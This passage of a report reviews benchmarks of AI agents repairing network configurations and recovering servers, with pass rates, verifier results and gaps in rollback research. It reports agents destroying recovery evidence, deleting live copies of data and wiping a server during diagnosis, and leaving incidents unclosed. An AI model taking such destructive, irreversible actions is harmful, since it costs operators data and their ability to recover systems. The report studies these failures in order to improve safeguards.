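In one successful run, an agent steering traffic for three blocks of addresses had to undo its own mistake. Its rule for the third block had silently replaced its rule for the first. The agent noticed when it checked the routes, removed the later rule, restored the earlier one and handled the third block on a different router. It could do this because its context contained both changes. If two agents had written the rules, the second might never have learned that it had overwritten the first agent's rule.

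Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, tested repair on a larger scale, with 231 faulty configurations, each with up to eight faults, for networks of up to 754 devices. The faults affected less than 1% of the configuration lines on average but broke up to half of the network's requirements. The team compared agents that worked step by step with models that had to answer in one attempt. The agents fixed 12% more on average and caused 17% less new damage.

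The team then let agents check each edit with a verifier, a program that calculates how the network would behave. Of all the requirements that were broken before or after the repair, the fix score is the share that the agent restored, and the regression score is the share that it newly broke.

| Model | Verifier during repair | Fix score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
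| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Access to a verifier made both models safer, but GPT-5 mini also fixed less, perhaps because it became more cautious. Its best fix score was 49.1%, when it had the verifier and received the whole configuration at the start. With repairs this incomplete, an operator should keep rollback ready while an agent attempts a fix. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

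Asadli and colleagues had their agents edit an offline copy, so a bad edit harmed nobody and was easy to reverse. Preparing a repair on a copy is sensible for a real network too, but the copy goes out of date if other agents keep changing the live network, so the operator would have to verify the repair again just before applying it.

### Whether a recovery lasts

A repair can restore service and still leave work unfinished. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with 12 tasks on containers, virtual machines and physical servers, including restoring power to a server, repairing a network card's settings and recovering a damaged database. The team tested 18 combinations of model and coding tool, with three attempts at each task.

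The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all 18, the pass rate depended on what the team checked:

| Type of check | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The service works | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts, for example after a restart | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent has cleaned up | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The clean-up figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not hold for other tasks. In one of them, agents restored access to a data service but almost always left the incident marked as open. Such leftovers matter more when several agents share a network, because a traffic agent that reads an old incident marker may keep avoiding a path that works again.

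A repair that disappears after a restart is just as troublesome. If an agent doesn't save the repair to a router's start-up configuration, the old fault may return when the router restarts a week later, and the operator may blame whichever agent made the latest change.

Some agents also destroyed what they needed for recovery. In the database task, opening the database before copying its log could erase the changes the agent was supposed to recover. Gao and colleagues saw this kind of destructive diagnosis in 13 of the 18 combinations. One agent deleted live copies of data, and another wiped a server to make it rejoin its group. An operator can reduce this risk by having a separate program save the evidence before the agent begins diagnosis.

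None of these four benchmarks tests recovery while several independent agents are writing. Liu and colleagues, Asadli and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues gave each task to one agent, and Liu and colleagues also left rollback procedures out of scope. Clark and colleagues included problems with several simultaneous faults, but only one agent system worked on each problem. STRATUS lets only one of its agents write at a time. The results help an operator estimate how often a single agent's repair will work, but not how often other agents will interfere with it.

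### Reports from production

Reports from live networks mostly concern diagnosis, so they do little to fill this gap. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues reviewed, seven have evidence from production or other operational settings, and six of those seven are read-only. Asadli and colleagues name three systems that large companies use in production: NetAssistant at ByteDance, BiAn at Alibaba and Confucius at Meta. The first two diagnose or locate network faults, which does not show that they can safely reverse a change.

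Such reports usually come from the companies that built the systems. These companies have better access to real failures than outside researchers do, but they also choose which systems and results to report. A company may report that its agent shortened outages but leave out any rollbacks that failed.

Evidence from production is also scarce in related fields. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* graded 1,003 studies of cloud reliability by where researchers tested their methods, and found that 15.8% used production data or deployments. The survey excluded telecom network management, where the share could be different.

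Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works (about 6%) on agents that keep state between tasks offer any form of rollback. They counted three abilities as rollback: correcting an agent's stored information, reversing a partly finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest and the most important for a network. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are less likely to have missed a large body of it, but they describe their figures as estimates. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state had become corrupted, or what resources it took. Operators therefore have to measure how long their own rollbacks take and how often they work, using drills in which the other agents keep running.
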